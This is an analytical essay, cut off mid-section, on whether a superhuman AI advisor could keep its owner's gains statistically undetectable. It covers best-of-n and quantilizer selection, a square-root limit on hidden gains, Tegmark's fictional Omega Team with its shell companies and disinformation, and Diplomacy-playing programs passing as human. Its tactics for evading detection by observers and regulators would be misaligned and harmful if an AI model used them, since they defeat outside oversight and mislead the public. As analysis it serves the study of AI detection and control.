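# Could a Superhuman Advisor Make Its Own Advice Undetectable?

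## The argument and what has to be judged

An AI advisor answers questions and proposes plans but does not act in the world itself. People decide whether to follow the advice, and they carry it out. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions, "genie" for one that carries out one command and waits for the next, and "sovereign" for one that pursues long-range aims on its own. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, lists two of Bostrom's points that matter for advisors. The first is that each kind of AI can more or less do the work of the others, so restricting an AI to advice does not firmly limit what its user can achieve. The second is that an oracle that works exactly as intended can still serve a bad purpose.

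Suppose that a person or group, the owner, secretly has an advisor whose advice is better than any human's. Rivals cannot see the advisor, but they can see some of the owner's plans and results. The observer is a rival, such as a competing firm, a regulator or an intelligence service, who studies these to work out whether an advisor is behind them. The argument examined here is that the owner can ask for plans that succeed and also leave the observer nothing to find, because concealment is itself a planning problem and the owner has the best planner in the world. It is a reply to the expectation that success will sooner or later give the owner away, because people ask questions about anyone who keeps winning.

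Part of this setting already exists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, from more than two dozen sources, that the two companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that insiders are debating whether to keep future models internal. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) expects the gap to widen, because a delay of a few months covers a larger difference in ability as progress speeds up, and because preparing a release (misuse filters, legal review, extra training) slows the research that the internal models assist. Neither company is a secret owner, since the models are publicly known. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and a hidden owner would have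 to forgo publicizing that kind of achievement.

The argument also makes the large assumption that the advisor is honest with its owner. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". But only the advisor's ability to fool outsiders on its owner's behalf bears on detection, not whether it fools the owner.

### Why an owner would want secrecy

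An owner whose secret gets out faces copying, theft and attack, of which copying is the mildest. A rival who sees that a strategy works can adopt it, and a rival who can query the advisor can train another model on its answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describes Chinese developers training models on the output of leading American ones. The parallel is loose, because outsiders can query those American models but could not query a secret advisor. Still, rivals who know that a better system exists have a reason to seek access to it.

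The literature on states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, discusses both theft and attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of such a system, by cyberattack or even by missile strike. If they are right, rivals would have a reason to strike an advisor as soon as they knew it existed. The commentary adds that spying to monitor a rival's progress differs little from stealing the secrets outright. It also describes a state that plants false information to seem less advanced than it is, and suggests that an advanced AI could make this deception more effective. This resembles the argument about the advisor, except that such a state hides the building of its AI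 (chips, data centers, researchers), whereas the advisor's owner must hide the effects of using it.

Secrecy protects the owner's lead. Bostrom calls the largest possible lead a decisive strategic advantage, one big enough for its holder to completely dominate all rivals. According to Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a project gains such an advantage if it is far enough ahead of the next project, and the leaders in some historical races were ahead by a few months to a few years. Governments that see an intelligence explosion coming may monitor the projects or take them over. They would find large projects easy to watch, but might struggle to trace a small one designed for secrecy from the outset.

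In the same notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees, arguing that new technologies usually spread and that a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and considers this conceivable but unlikely. Small groups also tend to sell or lease their technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. On this view, an owner who hides the advisor gives up the income from selling its services from the start. An advisor could secretly make its owner very rich without bringing the owner anywhere near dominance, so a verdict on the argument has to treat wealth and dominance as separate outcomes.

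### The three parts of the argument

A poster in the forum thread *what are the chances that superhuman agents are already* argued informally that someone hiding a superhuman agent would not risk revealing it through games or conspicuous software contributions. The owner could instead work through many accounts in many styles, as operators of social media bots already do. The full argument is more systematic and depends on the advisor meeting three requirements together.

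The advisor searches only among plans that a capable human could have produced (the "plausibility constraint") and proposes the best one. An observer who obtains the plan may find it clever, but will find nothing in it that only a superhuman could have produced.

The wins must come through unconnected channels, meaning separate fields, companies, accounts or markets in which the owner acts. Ten businesses that each do somewhat better than expected attract less notice than one business with all the gains, as long as nobody knows the ten share an owner. An observer who does know can pool the evidence, which means combining the results from all ten in one test.

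The results must also stay below statistical detection. The owner's record is the series of results from many decisions, and the baseline is the record expected without the advisor. The owner wins a little more often than the baseline, or by a little more, and passes up any further improvement the advisor could provide. The hidden gain is the total improvement the owner collects this way without detection. Its size over a long run depends on how fast small improvements add up as evidence.

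The argument is appealing because in each case the advisor designs the advice and could anticipate any test a human observer could devise. The advisor can find the best plan that would pass a given test, but that plan is often worse than the best one available without the test, and much of the dispute is about how much worse.

### Tegmark's Omega Team

The fullest statement of the argument is a fictional story from MIT professor Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, secretly builds an AI named Prometheus that repeatedly redesigns itself over a weekend. Their chief executive has warned them that governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut the project down or steal its code. Prometheus has no Internet connection and sends messages and documents to a single computer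 the team controls. This makes it close to a pure advisor, although the team also runs some programs it writes.

The team begins with online piecework. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks such as transcribing audio, programs written by Prometheus work through thousands of accounts the team has opened under invented names. Each dollar spent on computing brings in more than two. The money doubles every eight hours until tasks begin to run short, and the team finds it cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without drawing unwanted attention.

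The team next starts a media company. It begins with animation so that nobody asks who the actors are, and it does not use Prometheus's later ability to simulate actors whom no viewer could tell from real people. The company claims to buy most of its films from independent producers, all of them invented, in places such as Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk, where few journalists would go to check. As cover, the team hires real screenwriters around the world, none of whom know about Prometheus. Shell companies with no visible connection to one another own its data centers. When the team moves into hardware, it gives its engineers research reports by Prometheus and pretends that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Startups in South Korea, Finland, Germany and the United States then announce one breakthrough after another, while lawyers hide that the startups all have the same owner.

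All three parts of the argument appear in this list. To maintain several of the disguises, the team forgoes income above the limit, gives up live-action film, and pays writers whom the company does not need. The team also gives up computer games, but out of fear that Prometheus would escape through them. Prometheus supplies the growth plan and the products, but the humans plan most of the concealment themselves, and they set up the false accounts and shell companies months before the launch. In the argument about the advisor, the AI handles the concealment as well. It might do that better than people would, but Tegmark's plot contains no substantial example of it.

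The media company overtakes Netflix after two months and earns more than $100 million a day after three, and outsiders begin to speculate that its owners have strong AI. The team responds with a disinformation campaign, which mostly works. Later, investment firms around the world find that their trading algorithms have begun to do worse than simple index funds, as if an unseen opponent were outsmarting them. This detail is useful because the evidence is in the losers' records, which the winner cannot edit. The team does not apply the daily limit from the piecework phase to the film business, because there is now more to earn and it is willing to attract attention in order to grow.

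The story proves nothing because it is fiction. Its author decided that nobody would follow the money through the shell companies. A commenter under Grace's notes wrote the opposite ending, in which a hedge fund develops a secret AI, its competitors recognize the advantage at once, and insider-trading investigators arrive before the AI has learned anything else. Choosing between the two endings requires an account of what observers can infer and how much evidence they need to infer it.

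### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

An observer who tests for an advisor has to decide whether the owner has one, and can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is concluding that there is an advisor when there is none, and a miss is failing to notice one that exists. AI Frontiers gives an example of each from the rivalry between states. In the false alarm, American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, when the chips are for a national cloud service. This could lead to needless sabotage and retaliation. In the miss, American spies might overlook a powerful new model design, which could allow China to become dominant.

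With the evidence fixed, an observer who wants fewer misses must accept more false alarms. "Undetectable" should therefore mean that no test available to the observer keeps both error rates tolerable, even if the advisor leaves some trace. How much error an observer will tolerate depends on the harm each kind would do. A casino that can stop taking someone's bets needs far less proof than a government considering an airstrike.

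Suppose an owner enters 100 separate ventures and, without an advisor, would have a 50% chance of succeeding in each. The expected number of successes is 50, but luck moves the actual number up or down. The standard deviation measures the typical size of that movement. Here it is the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 5, so totals between 45 and 55 are unremarkable.

A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a result and its expected value. An owner with 60 successes has a z-score of (60 − 50) / 5 = 2. Luck alone produces 60 or more successes about three times in a hundred. That looks suspicious if the observer chose to examine this owner before seeing any results. But if the observer screens a thousand people who have no advisor, close to thirty of them will do as well by chance, and each is a potential false alarm.

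KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the average evidence per observation that separates two probability distributions. For each possible outcome, one takes the probability with an advisor, divides it by the probability without, takes the natural logarithm, and weights the answer by the probability with an advisor. The sum is in units called nats. If the advisor raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the sum is

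0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.02 nats per venture.

Evidence from independent ventures adds up, so 100 of them yield about 2 nats. Each nat multiplies the odds that an advisor is involved by about 2.7, and 2 nats multiply them by about 7.5. An observer who started with odds of one in a thousand would now put them at a little under one in a hundred, which justifies a closer look but little more. The detection budget is the amount of such evidence the owner can leave before the observer's test becomes reliable.

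### The plan and the record

The calculation used only the number of successes, so it would give the same result if the observer had never read a plan. The content of a plan and the record of results are separate things to examine, and an owner who passes one check may fail the other.

The forum post *The AI, the best human advisor* gives a clear example, although its aim is safety, not concealment from rivals. It proposes limiting a powerful AI to advice that a human could have given. The AI sits in a sealed box with an emulation of a human brain, and people outside receive one message without knowing which of the two wrote it. They want advice that will earn them ten million dollars within a year. The emulated human, given three weeks to think, has a 0.1% chance of producing such advice, and the AI is almost certain to produce it. The AI may only send a message that the human had at least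 a 0.01% chance of sending, so the content is designed to pass inspection. But if the ten million dollars arrive, the odds that the AI wrote the advice rise by a factor of about 1,000. That single success provides 6.9 nats of evidence, about as much as 340 of the small ventures would yield on average.

This is not a problem for the scheme in the post, because the scheme does not require hiding the success. The only question there is what further evidence of the AI remains once everyone knows that the money has come in. A secret owner, however, must hide the success or make it look ordinary. One reader objected that a fund manager with an outstanding long-term record can remain almost unknown, so outperformance need not draw attention. That may well be true, but the evidence stays in the record for any observer who later tests it.

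An advisor's plans can also give it away when its results look ordinary. A company might use a chemical process that no living chemist could have devised and still earn an average profit. Its accounts would show nothing unusual, but one competent reader of the process description would be enough to expose it. The advisor can guard against that reader by making its plans look human, and against a statistician by keeping its results modest. Spreading the wins over several channels helps mainly against the statistician, and only as long as the observer cannot connect them.

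Judging the argument therefore requires answering several questions in order, because if the argument does badly enough on an early one, the later ones no longer matter.

1. How much better than ordinary human plans can a plan be if a capable human could have produced it?
2. If the plans pass inspection, how large a hidden gain can a long record contain before it exhausts the detection budget?
3. Does spreading the wins over unconnected channels enlarge that gain, or does pooling undo the benefit?
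4. How well do the owner and the observer each know the baseline, on which both of their calculations rest?
5. Do the calculated limits agree with measurements from a field where people have taken small amounts of machine help, such as chess?
6. Is the gain that remains worth having, and for which decisions would an owner risk using it?
7. Would rivals with AI of their own close the gap, or learn the secret by some route other than plans and results?

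## How good a plan can be while still looking human

The plausibility constraint is too vague to use in a calculation, because a capable human could in principle type any text. Suppose instead that many capable people, each with the owner's position and information, write a plan for the same problem. The advisor reads n of these plans, predicts how well each would work, and gives the owner the best one without adding ideas of its own. With n at 10, the owner gets the best plan from a small office, and with n at 10,000, the best from a profession.

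Developers of language models use the same procedure, called best-of-n sampling, to get better answers. The model writes n answers, a scoring program ranks them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Most of the mathematics also applies to plans.

### What the best of n plans is worth

We assume that the quality of capable people's plans, meaning whatever the owner wants more of, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The gains below are in standard deviations above the average human plan.

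| n | Average gain, perfect foresight | Average gain, foresight correlation of 0.5 | Chance of beating one more human plan, perfect foresight | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 91% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 99% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 99.9% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 99.99% | 8.2 |

If competent managers' plans for a factory would earn $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, the best of 100 would earn about $15 million, which is a large improvement for a plan that a human wrote. But the gain is proportional to how much human plans vary. Where capable people all do about equally well, even a very clever advisor can gain little by choosing among their plans.

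The gain also grows slowly. Going from 10 plans to 100 adds about one standard deviation, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.6. A plan six standard deviations above average turns up about once in a billion drafts. An advisor might be able to devise such a plan, but an owner who respects the constraint could not use it.

A bell curve describes some fields badly. Among startups, a few plans earn most of the money, and the best of 100 can be worth many times the average. But whatever the distribution, choosing the best of n drafts makes no plan more than n times as likely as before. The advisor can only choose a plan that appears among the drafts, and if a single draft has probability p of being a given plan, the probability that the plan appears at least once in n drafts is at most n × p.

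*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that the advisor chooses a given plan. If F is the fraction of human plans that are no better than that plan, and F⁻ is the fraction that are strictly worse, the probability is Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. For example, if one person in 1,000 would write the best plan available and n is 100, the advisor chooses that plan with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, just under the limit of 10%.

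The limit applies to a plan's results as well as to the plan itself. If human plans have a 0.1% chance of making the owner a fortune, the best of 100 has at most a 10% chance. The limit also applies to any test an observer might run on the plan. If a test wrongly flags one human plan in 1,000, it will flag the advisor's plan at most 10% of the time when n is 100. For a single plan, this strongly supports the argument, but the advisor becomes easier to detect as evidence from many plans adds up.

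KL divergence gives the average evidence, not the maximum. For the best of n plans, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats when n is 100. That would typically move an observer from odds of one in a thousand to about one in 27. This observer has to know how often people would write each plan and how good each plan is. An observer who cannot rank the plans learns less, and this difference matters once rivals have AI that can rank them.

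Researchers had long treated that formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every individual output is so rare that n drafts seldom repeat one, which is true of a long business plan but not of a decision to buy or sell. If an owner takes advice only on decisions of that second kind, each choice reveals very little about whether the owner had help, even if the stakes are enormous.

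A cleverer way of selecting plans would not gain much more for the same amount of evidence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses inequalities that limit the gain for a given KL divergence. If plan quality is normally distributed, they imply a gain of at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations. At 3.6 nats that limit is 2.69, and picking the best of 100 plans already gains 2.51.

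Imperfect foresight reduces the owner's gain far more. The advisor ranks plans by predicted quality, and the top plan tends to rank first partly because the advisor has overestimated it. If predicted and actual quality have a correlation of 0.5, the owner gets half the predicted gain, so the best of 100 plans yields 1.25 standard deviations instead of 2.51. The advisor would need to compare roughly two million plans to get back to 2.51. Superhuman judgment raises the correlation, but it can't predict the part of the outcome that depends on luck.

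People can also rank plans. If the owner's staff had the same 100 drafts and their predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the results, they would gain 0.5 standard deviations without the advisor. The advisor would then add 0.75 standard deviations.

### Whether undetectable means unimportant

An advisor that left no detectable trace might not have accomplished much. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) consider this inference in the context of AI safety in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They want an AI that does its task and otherwise leaves the world alone, so they subtract a penalty for impact from its score on the task. They define impact by comparing the world in which the AI runs with the world in which it was never turned on.

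Armstrong and Levinstein begin their section "Undetectable means unimpactful?" with a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record survives. They say that if nobody today can tell from all the evidence whether this person existed, the person's impact was very probably low.

To measure this, they imagine an ideal reasoner who receives randomly chosen pieces of data about the world, perhaps 50 years after the AI was turned on. The reasoner compares how probable the data are with the AI and without it. The measure is the share of all the data needed before the expected ratio of the two probabilities passes 10 to 1 in either direction. This share is small for an AI that has reshaped the world, because it leaves traces nearly everywhere, and much larger for one that has changed little.

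The same threshold applies to a single best-of-n plan. For an observer who knows how common and how good every plan is, the expected ratio is n²/(2n − 1), which first exceeds 10 at n = 20. The best of 19 plans therefore stays below the threshold, and it is worth about 1.84 standard deviations more than the average plan. In the factory example, that is an extra $3.7 million on a $10 million plan.

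A deeper problem with the inference is that the strength of the evidence for an advisor depends on how unlikely the result was beforehand, not on how much was at stake. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that this should count as low impact because any number of small things could have tipped the result. That is reasonable when the AI did not foresee the effect. But an advisor that did foresee it could turn an even chance into a near certainty, and Alice's victory would only double the odds that there was an advisor. Even making an outcome with a 10% chance certain would raise those odds no more than tenfold.

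The same objection applies to the Londoner. Someone whose chance remark changed a minister's mind about a war might have left no record either, and historians would credit the minister.

In another of their examples, an asteroid is approaching Earth, and a laser needs two coordinates to deflect it. Two AIs each supply one coordinate. Each AI counts as low impact assuming the other is switched off, because one coordinate isn't enough to aim the laser. With both coordinates, the laser deflects the asteroid and saves the Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein intend this as a way to get useful work out of restricted systems, but it also means that checking each output separately can miss a very large joint effect.

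The inference holds for an owner whose aims, such as taking over the world, require many improbable things to happen, but not for one who needs only a few outcomes that were fairly likely anyway.

Armstrong and Levinstein use this when they ask how a restricted AI could still make its users rich. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If it is off, a random selector picks one instead. Later the users announce whether their stock outperformed all the others, which a random pick would do one time in 1,000. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it pushes its users toward a result they might have reached anyway. As with the boxed advisor's ten million dollars, the advice looks ordinary, but its success raises the odds that an AI gave it by a factor of up to 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

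An owner hiding the advisor would want less conspicuous success. If the advisor chose at random among the 100 best stocks, the factor would fall to 10, or 2.3 nats. With normally distributed returns and perfect foresight, the average gain would fall from 3.24 standard deviations to about 1.75, so the owner would keep more than half of the gain while leaving a third as much evidence.

### Choosing at random from the top of the human range

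AI safety researchers call a system that selects this way a quantilizer. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer takes a distribution of actions, such as one weighted by how likely a human is to perform each action, ranks the actions by expected usefulness, and picks at random from the top fraction. It is a compromise between imitating people and looking for the best possible action.

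Taylor wanted to protect against actions that score well but turn out to be disastrous. A system that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of following the human distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. These bounds hold because a quantilizer that uses the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the human distribution, as Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* This is the same cap as for the best of n, with 1/q in place of n. If the cost is defined as the observer raising the alarm, the bound also limits the risk of exposure.

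Under the same cap, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of plans gains 2.67 standard deviations, slightly more than the 2.51 from best-of-n selection with n = 100. But it also produces more evidence on average (4.6 nats against 3.6), because best-of-n selection occasionally gives the owner a mediocre plan and a quantilizer never does.

An advisor that ranks plans by a poor measure of what its owner wants could deliver plans that look human and gain nothing. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the measure used for ranking differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot had to travel forward, but the ranking rewarded it for leaning forward. A quantilizer restricted to the top 1% clearly outperformed plain imitation on this task, but less selective ones were barely better than imitation. In the other two tasks, which involved a car between two hills and a pinball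 game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two further objections to quantilizers, and both apply to a secret owner. First, somebody has to supply the trusted distribution. Second, narrowing the top fraction seems to improve performance, so the user keeps narrowing it until the system fails, possibly without warning. An owner who has done well with the best of 100 plans will be tempted to try the best of 1,000. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and most businesses and markets are repeated games.

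The distribution of human play is hard to obtain even in chess, where millions of games are public. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, collected games from Lichess, an online chess site, to study how strong people play. Between 76% and 98% of the raw data for ratings above 3000 came from declared bots or from accounts the site had flagged for breaking its terms. Carlson had to exclude 2,892 accounts. Few other fields have records that could be cleaned this thoroughly, and an advisor that mistook machine-assisted plans for human ones would overestimate how good a plan can be while still looking human.

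### Playing well while playing like a human

Researchers can test the trade-off in games, where they can measure both how well a program plays and how closely its play resembles people's. They usually measure resemblance by how often the program's top choice matches the move a human made. Even a perfect model of people would fall well short of 100%, since different people make different moves in the same position.

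Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, began with programs trained only to imitate humans. They then added search, which looks ahead for better moves, together with a penalty for straying from the imitator. In the form they used for the board game Diplomacy, the program maximizes

expected reward − λ × KL divergence from the imitator.

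A large λ keeps the program's moves close to human ones, and a small λ lets it pursue the best move. The chess and Go experiments used a standard search method with a similar built-in penalty.

The search made the programs both stronger and more humanlike. In chess, the share of moves that matched those of players rated about 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and in Go the share that matched professionals' moves rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The programs with search won more than 85% of their games against the imitators. In Diplomacy, the program with one search setting predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much.

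This helps the owner less than it appears to, because some of the gain only restored strength that imitation had lost. Imitation programs play worse than the people they copy, and the chess imitator fell hundreds of rating points short of the 1900-rated players it imitated. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people, and none of their results concern superhuman play.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a test against people in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for territory but need allies. The test consisted of 200 games without conversation, each with one program and six anonymous humans. Of the 48 participants who played more than two games, two versions of the paper's program, Diplodocus, had the highest average scores. They ranked first and third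 by an Elo rating model, though the margins of error are wide. Diplodocus plans as if everyone will stay fairly close to human habits, then strays further from those habits than the other players expect.

Cicero, built by an overlapping team, also had to talk with the other players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 games of an online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its training had penalized it for straying too far from human behavior. It scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. According to SciTechDaily, it played against 82 different people, and the researchers found no message in the games suggesting that anyone suspected an AI.

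Cicero is the closest thing to a real test of the plausibility constraint, and it passed. But its opponents were busy playing a game and had no particular reason to look for a machine, whereas the observer in the argument is looking for one. Cicero's results were also within human range, since some people in the league did as well or better.

Diplomacy also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Allies have to understand a move before they can support it, so human-like play is useful in itself. Jacob and colleagues found that a mild penalty for straying from human play raised the score. An earlier program that taught itself without human data was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in the full game with human-like players. Plans that need employees, partners or voters to cooperate probably resemble Diplomacy, so looking human may not make them less effective.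 Trading against strangers is more like chess, where an unfamiliar move can be the best one.

Carlson's *Matilda* is built much like the best-of-n model. Maia-3, a program that predicts human chess moves and uses the network design in *Chessformer* (2026), proposes the 16 most human-looking moves in a position. Stockfish, a superhuman chess engine, evaluates only those 16, and a small network learns to combine the two kinds of information. For players rated above 3000, the move they made was among the 16 candidates 99.7% of the time. In blitz games at that level, adding Stockfish's evaluations raised the share of human moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. The evaluations improved predictions very little for players rated between 2500 and 2800.

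The best human players, then, choose moves more like an engine's, so a move that an engine picks from a list of likely human moves looks less out of place among theirs. Matilda predicts what people play and isn't designed to win, so these figures don't measure how much strength an engine would lose if it were restricted to 16 moves. They do suggest that the constraint is looser for an owner with an outstanding reputation, because people already expect excellent plans from that owner.

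"A capable human" is also ambiguous, because a plan may be typical of capable people in general but quite untypical of this owner. Carlson cites earlier researchers who could identify individual chess players from their games with high accuracy. An observer who has followed the owner for years would compare the plan with the owner's past plans, which vary less than the range of plans the advisor has been drawing from.

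### Steps that no human would consider

An advisor that only selects among human plans cannot produce a step that no human would write. A skeptic of the argument could therefore say that the best plans consist largely of such steps, and that the constraint rules out most of what a superhuman advisor has to offer.

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished commentators and its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, with the 37th move of their second game. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), AlphaGo's team estimated that a human would have played it one time in 10,000. If an advisor were certain to recommend such a move, the move alone could multiply an observer's odds by 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Under best-of-100 selection, the move would come up at most 1% of the time. A human could still have played it, though, and the boxed advisor, with its threshold of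 0.01%, would barely have been allowed to suggest it.

The owner could reply that people can often understand such a step once they have seen it. The best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero taught itself the game without human examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activity for patterns that correspond to plans. They kept the patterns that contained information absent from human games and that another AI could learn, then found chess positions that illustrated each one.

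Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of positions. They then studied its calculations for those positions and attempted new ones that used the same ideas. Between the first and last tests, their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each test had only 12 or 16 positions, so the smallest improvement amounts to one more correct answer. There was no comparison group, and the new positions may have been easier. But the first scores are informative on their own, because they show that some of the best players in the world missed most of AlphaZero's moves.

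Their comments support the reply. One grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move where AlphaZero provoked a pawn advance. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained in ordinary chess terms what the pawn advance would cost Black. The same player described a pawn push in another position as "not natural" but could still explain its purpose. Schut and colleagues also noticed that grandmasters in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then decided against it. At least some of these moves were therefore ones that strong humans would consider but rarely play.

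Newer programs supply the explanations themselves. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* describes a method for stating in plain language why an engine rates one move above another, and scores each explanation by whether its ideas hold up in continuations not yet given to the method. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, a model that explains the moves it chooses. An advisor could presumably do the same for a business plan, and an owner who understood the reasons could defend the plan in a meeting.

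An explanation would satisfy an observer who asks whether the plan makes sense, but it would do much less to satisfy one who asks how often people come up with such plans. A good reason given afterward doesn't make the step any more common. The grandmaster who explained the provoked pawn advance so well had found none of AlphaZero's four plans of that type without help.

The difference grows with the length of the plan. Suppose a plan has three unusual steps, each of which one capable person in 100 would take, independently of the others. The owner can explain each step sensibly, and no single step would make an observer very suspicious. But only one person in a million would take all three. If an advisor were certain to recommend them, seeing all three would multiply the odds that the owner had used it by up to a million.

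## How much a long record of wins can hide

If every plan passes inspection, an observer's only evidence is the owner's record. Each small improvement over the baseline looks like luck, but over a long record good and bad luck tend to cancel, while the advisor's help accumulates.

### The square-root limit

The owner makes n decisions, and the results are independent of one another. We measure each result in standard deviations from its baseline and let the advisor improve every decision by d. The expected total then rises by n × d. Luck also moves the total, but because good and bad luck partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total is only √n. The observer's z-score is therefore, on average,

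z = (n × d) / √n = d√n.

To hold z at a fixed level, the owner must keep d down to z/√n, and the hidden gain is

n × (z/√n) = z√n.

A record 100 times as long can hide only ten times as much total gain. With 1,000 decisions and z = 1, the advisor can improve each decision by 0.032 standard deviations, for a total hidden gain of about 32 standard deviations. An owner who ignored detection and improved every decision by one standard deviation would gain 1,000. Secrecy therefore forfeits 97% of that gain over 1,000 decisions, and 99.9% over a million.

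Suppose the factories in the earlier example each earn $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. An owner of 100 such factories expects to earn $1 billion in total and could hide about $20 million more at z = 1, which is one standard deviation of the total. Using the best of 100 plans for every factory would add about $500 million.

The choice of z depends on how much risk the owner will accept. At z = 1, the false-alarm and miss rates of the best possible test sum to about 0.62 (for example, 31% each), compared with 1 for blind guessing. The table shows other values of z for a record of 1,000 decisions.

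| z | Hidden gain (standard deviations) | Evidence in the record (nats) | Lowest sum of error rates | Chance of detection at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 3% |
| 1 | 32 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 9% |
| 2 | 63 | 2 | 0.32 | 37% |
| 3 | 95 | 4.5 | 0.13 | 75% |
| 5 | 158 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 99.6% |

Taking more risk does not help the owner much. At z = 5, detection is almost certain, and the owner has still given up 84% of the possible gain.

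The square root appears because the evidence from each decision grows with the square of the improvement. In the example of 100 ventures, the advisor's improvement was 0.2 standard deviations, which gives 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats of evidence per venture. Halving the improvement would cut that evidence to a quarter. The owner could then make four times as many decisions for the same total evidence and gain twice as much in total.

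The detection budget covers the whole record and does not reset. An owner who sets d for 1,000 decisions and then makes 3,000 more at the same d will double the z-score to 2. Larger improvements use up the budget quickly. The advisor with imperfect foresight in the previous section added 0.75 standard deviations to what the owner's staff could achieve, and at that rate z reaches 3 after 16 decisions.

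The advisor could not hide a larger total gain by varying its help between decisions, even in response to earlier results. If the baseline results are independent and normally distributed, the earlier limit of √(2 × KL) on the gain from one plan becomes √(2 × n × KL) for a record of n decisions, where KL is the evidence in the whole record. With 0.5 nats and 1,000 decisions, the limit is 31.6 standard deviations, which the advisor already reaches by improving every decision equally. Uneven help usually does worse. If the advisor picks decisions at random and improves each by a full standard deviation, it can help with only about 25 of the 1,000 for the same 0.5 nats, a total gain of about 25 standard deviations.

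### The theorem from covert communication

Engineers found a similar limit when they studied how to hide the fact that a radio is transmitting. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, considered a sender, a recipient and a warden who listens for a signal. AWGN stands for additive white Gaussian noise, a standard model in which normally distributed random noise masks the signal. The sender and recipient share a secret codebook, and the warden knows everything else about their system.

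Bash and colleagues proved that if the sender knows a lower bound on the noise the warden faces, the sender can reliably transmit on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel while keeping the sum of the warden's error rates as close to 1 as desired. If the sender tries to exceed that order, then as n grows, either the warden becomes certain to notice or the recipient can no longer decode reliably.

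The proof starts with the two error rates of the warden's best test, which sum to 1 minus the total variation distance. This distance is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. It is awkward to calculate for a long series of observations, so Bash and colleagues bounded it using relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most √(KL/2). If an owner leaves 0.5 nats, the error rates therefore sum to at least 0.5 (the exact figure is 0.62).

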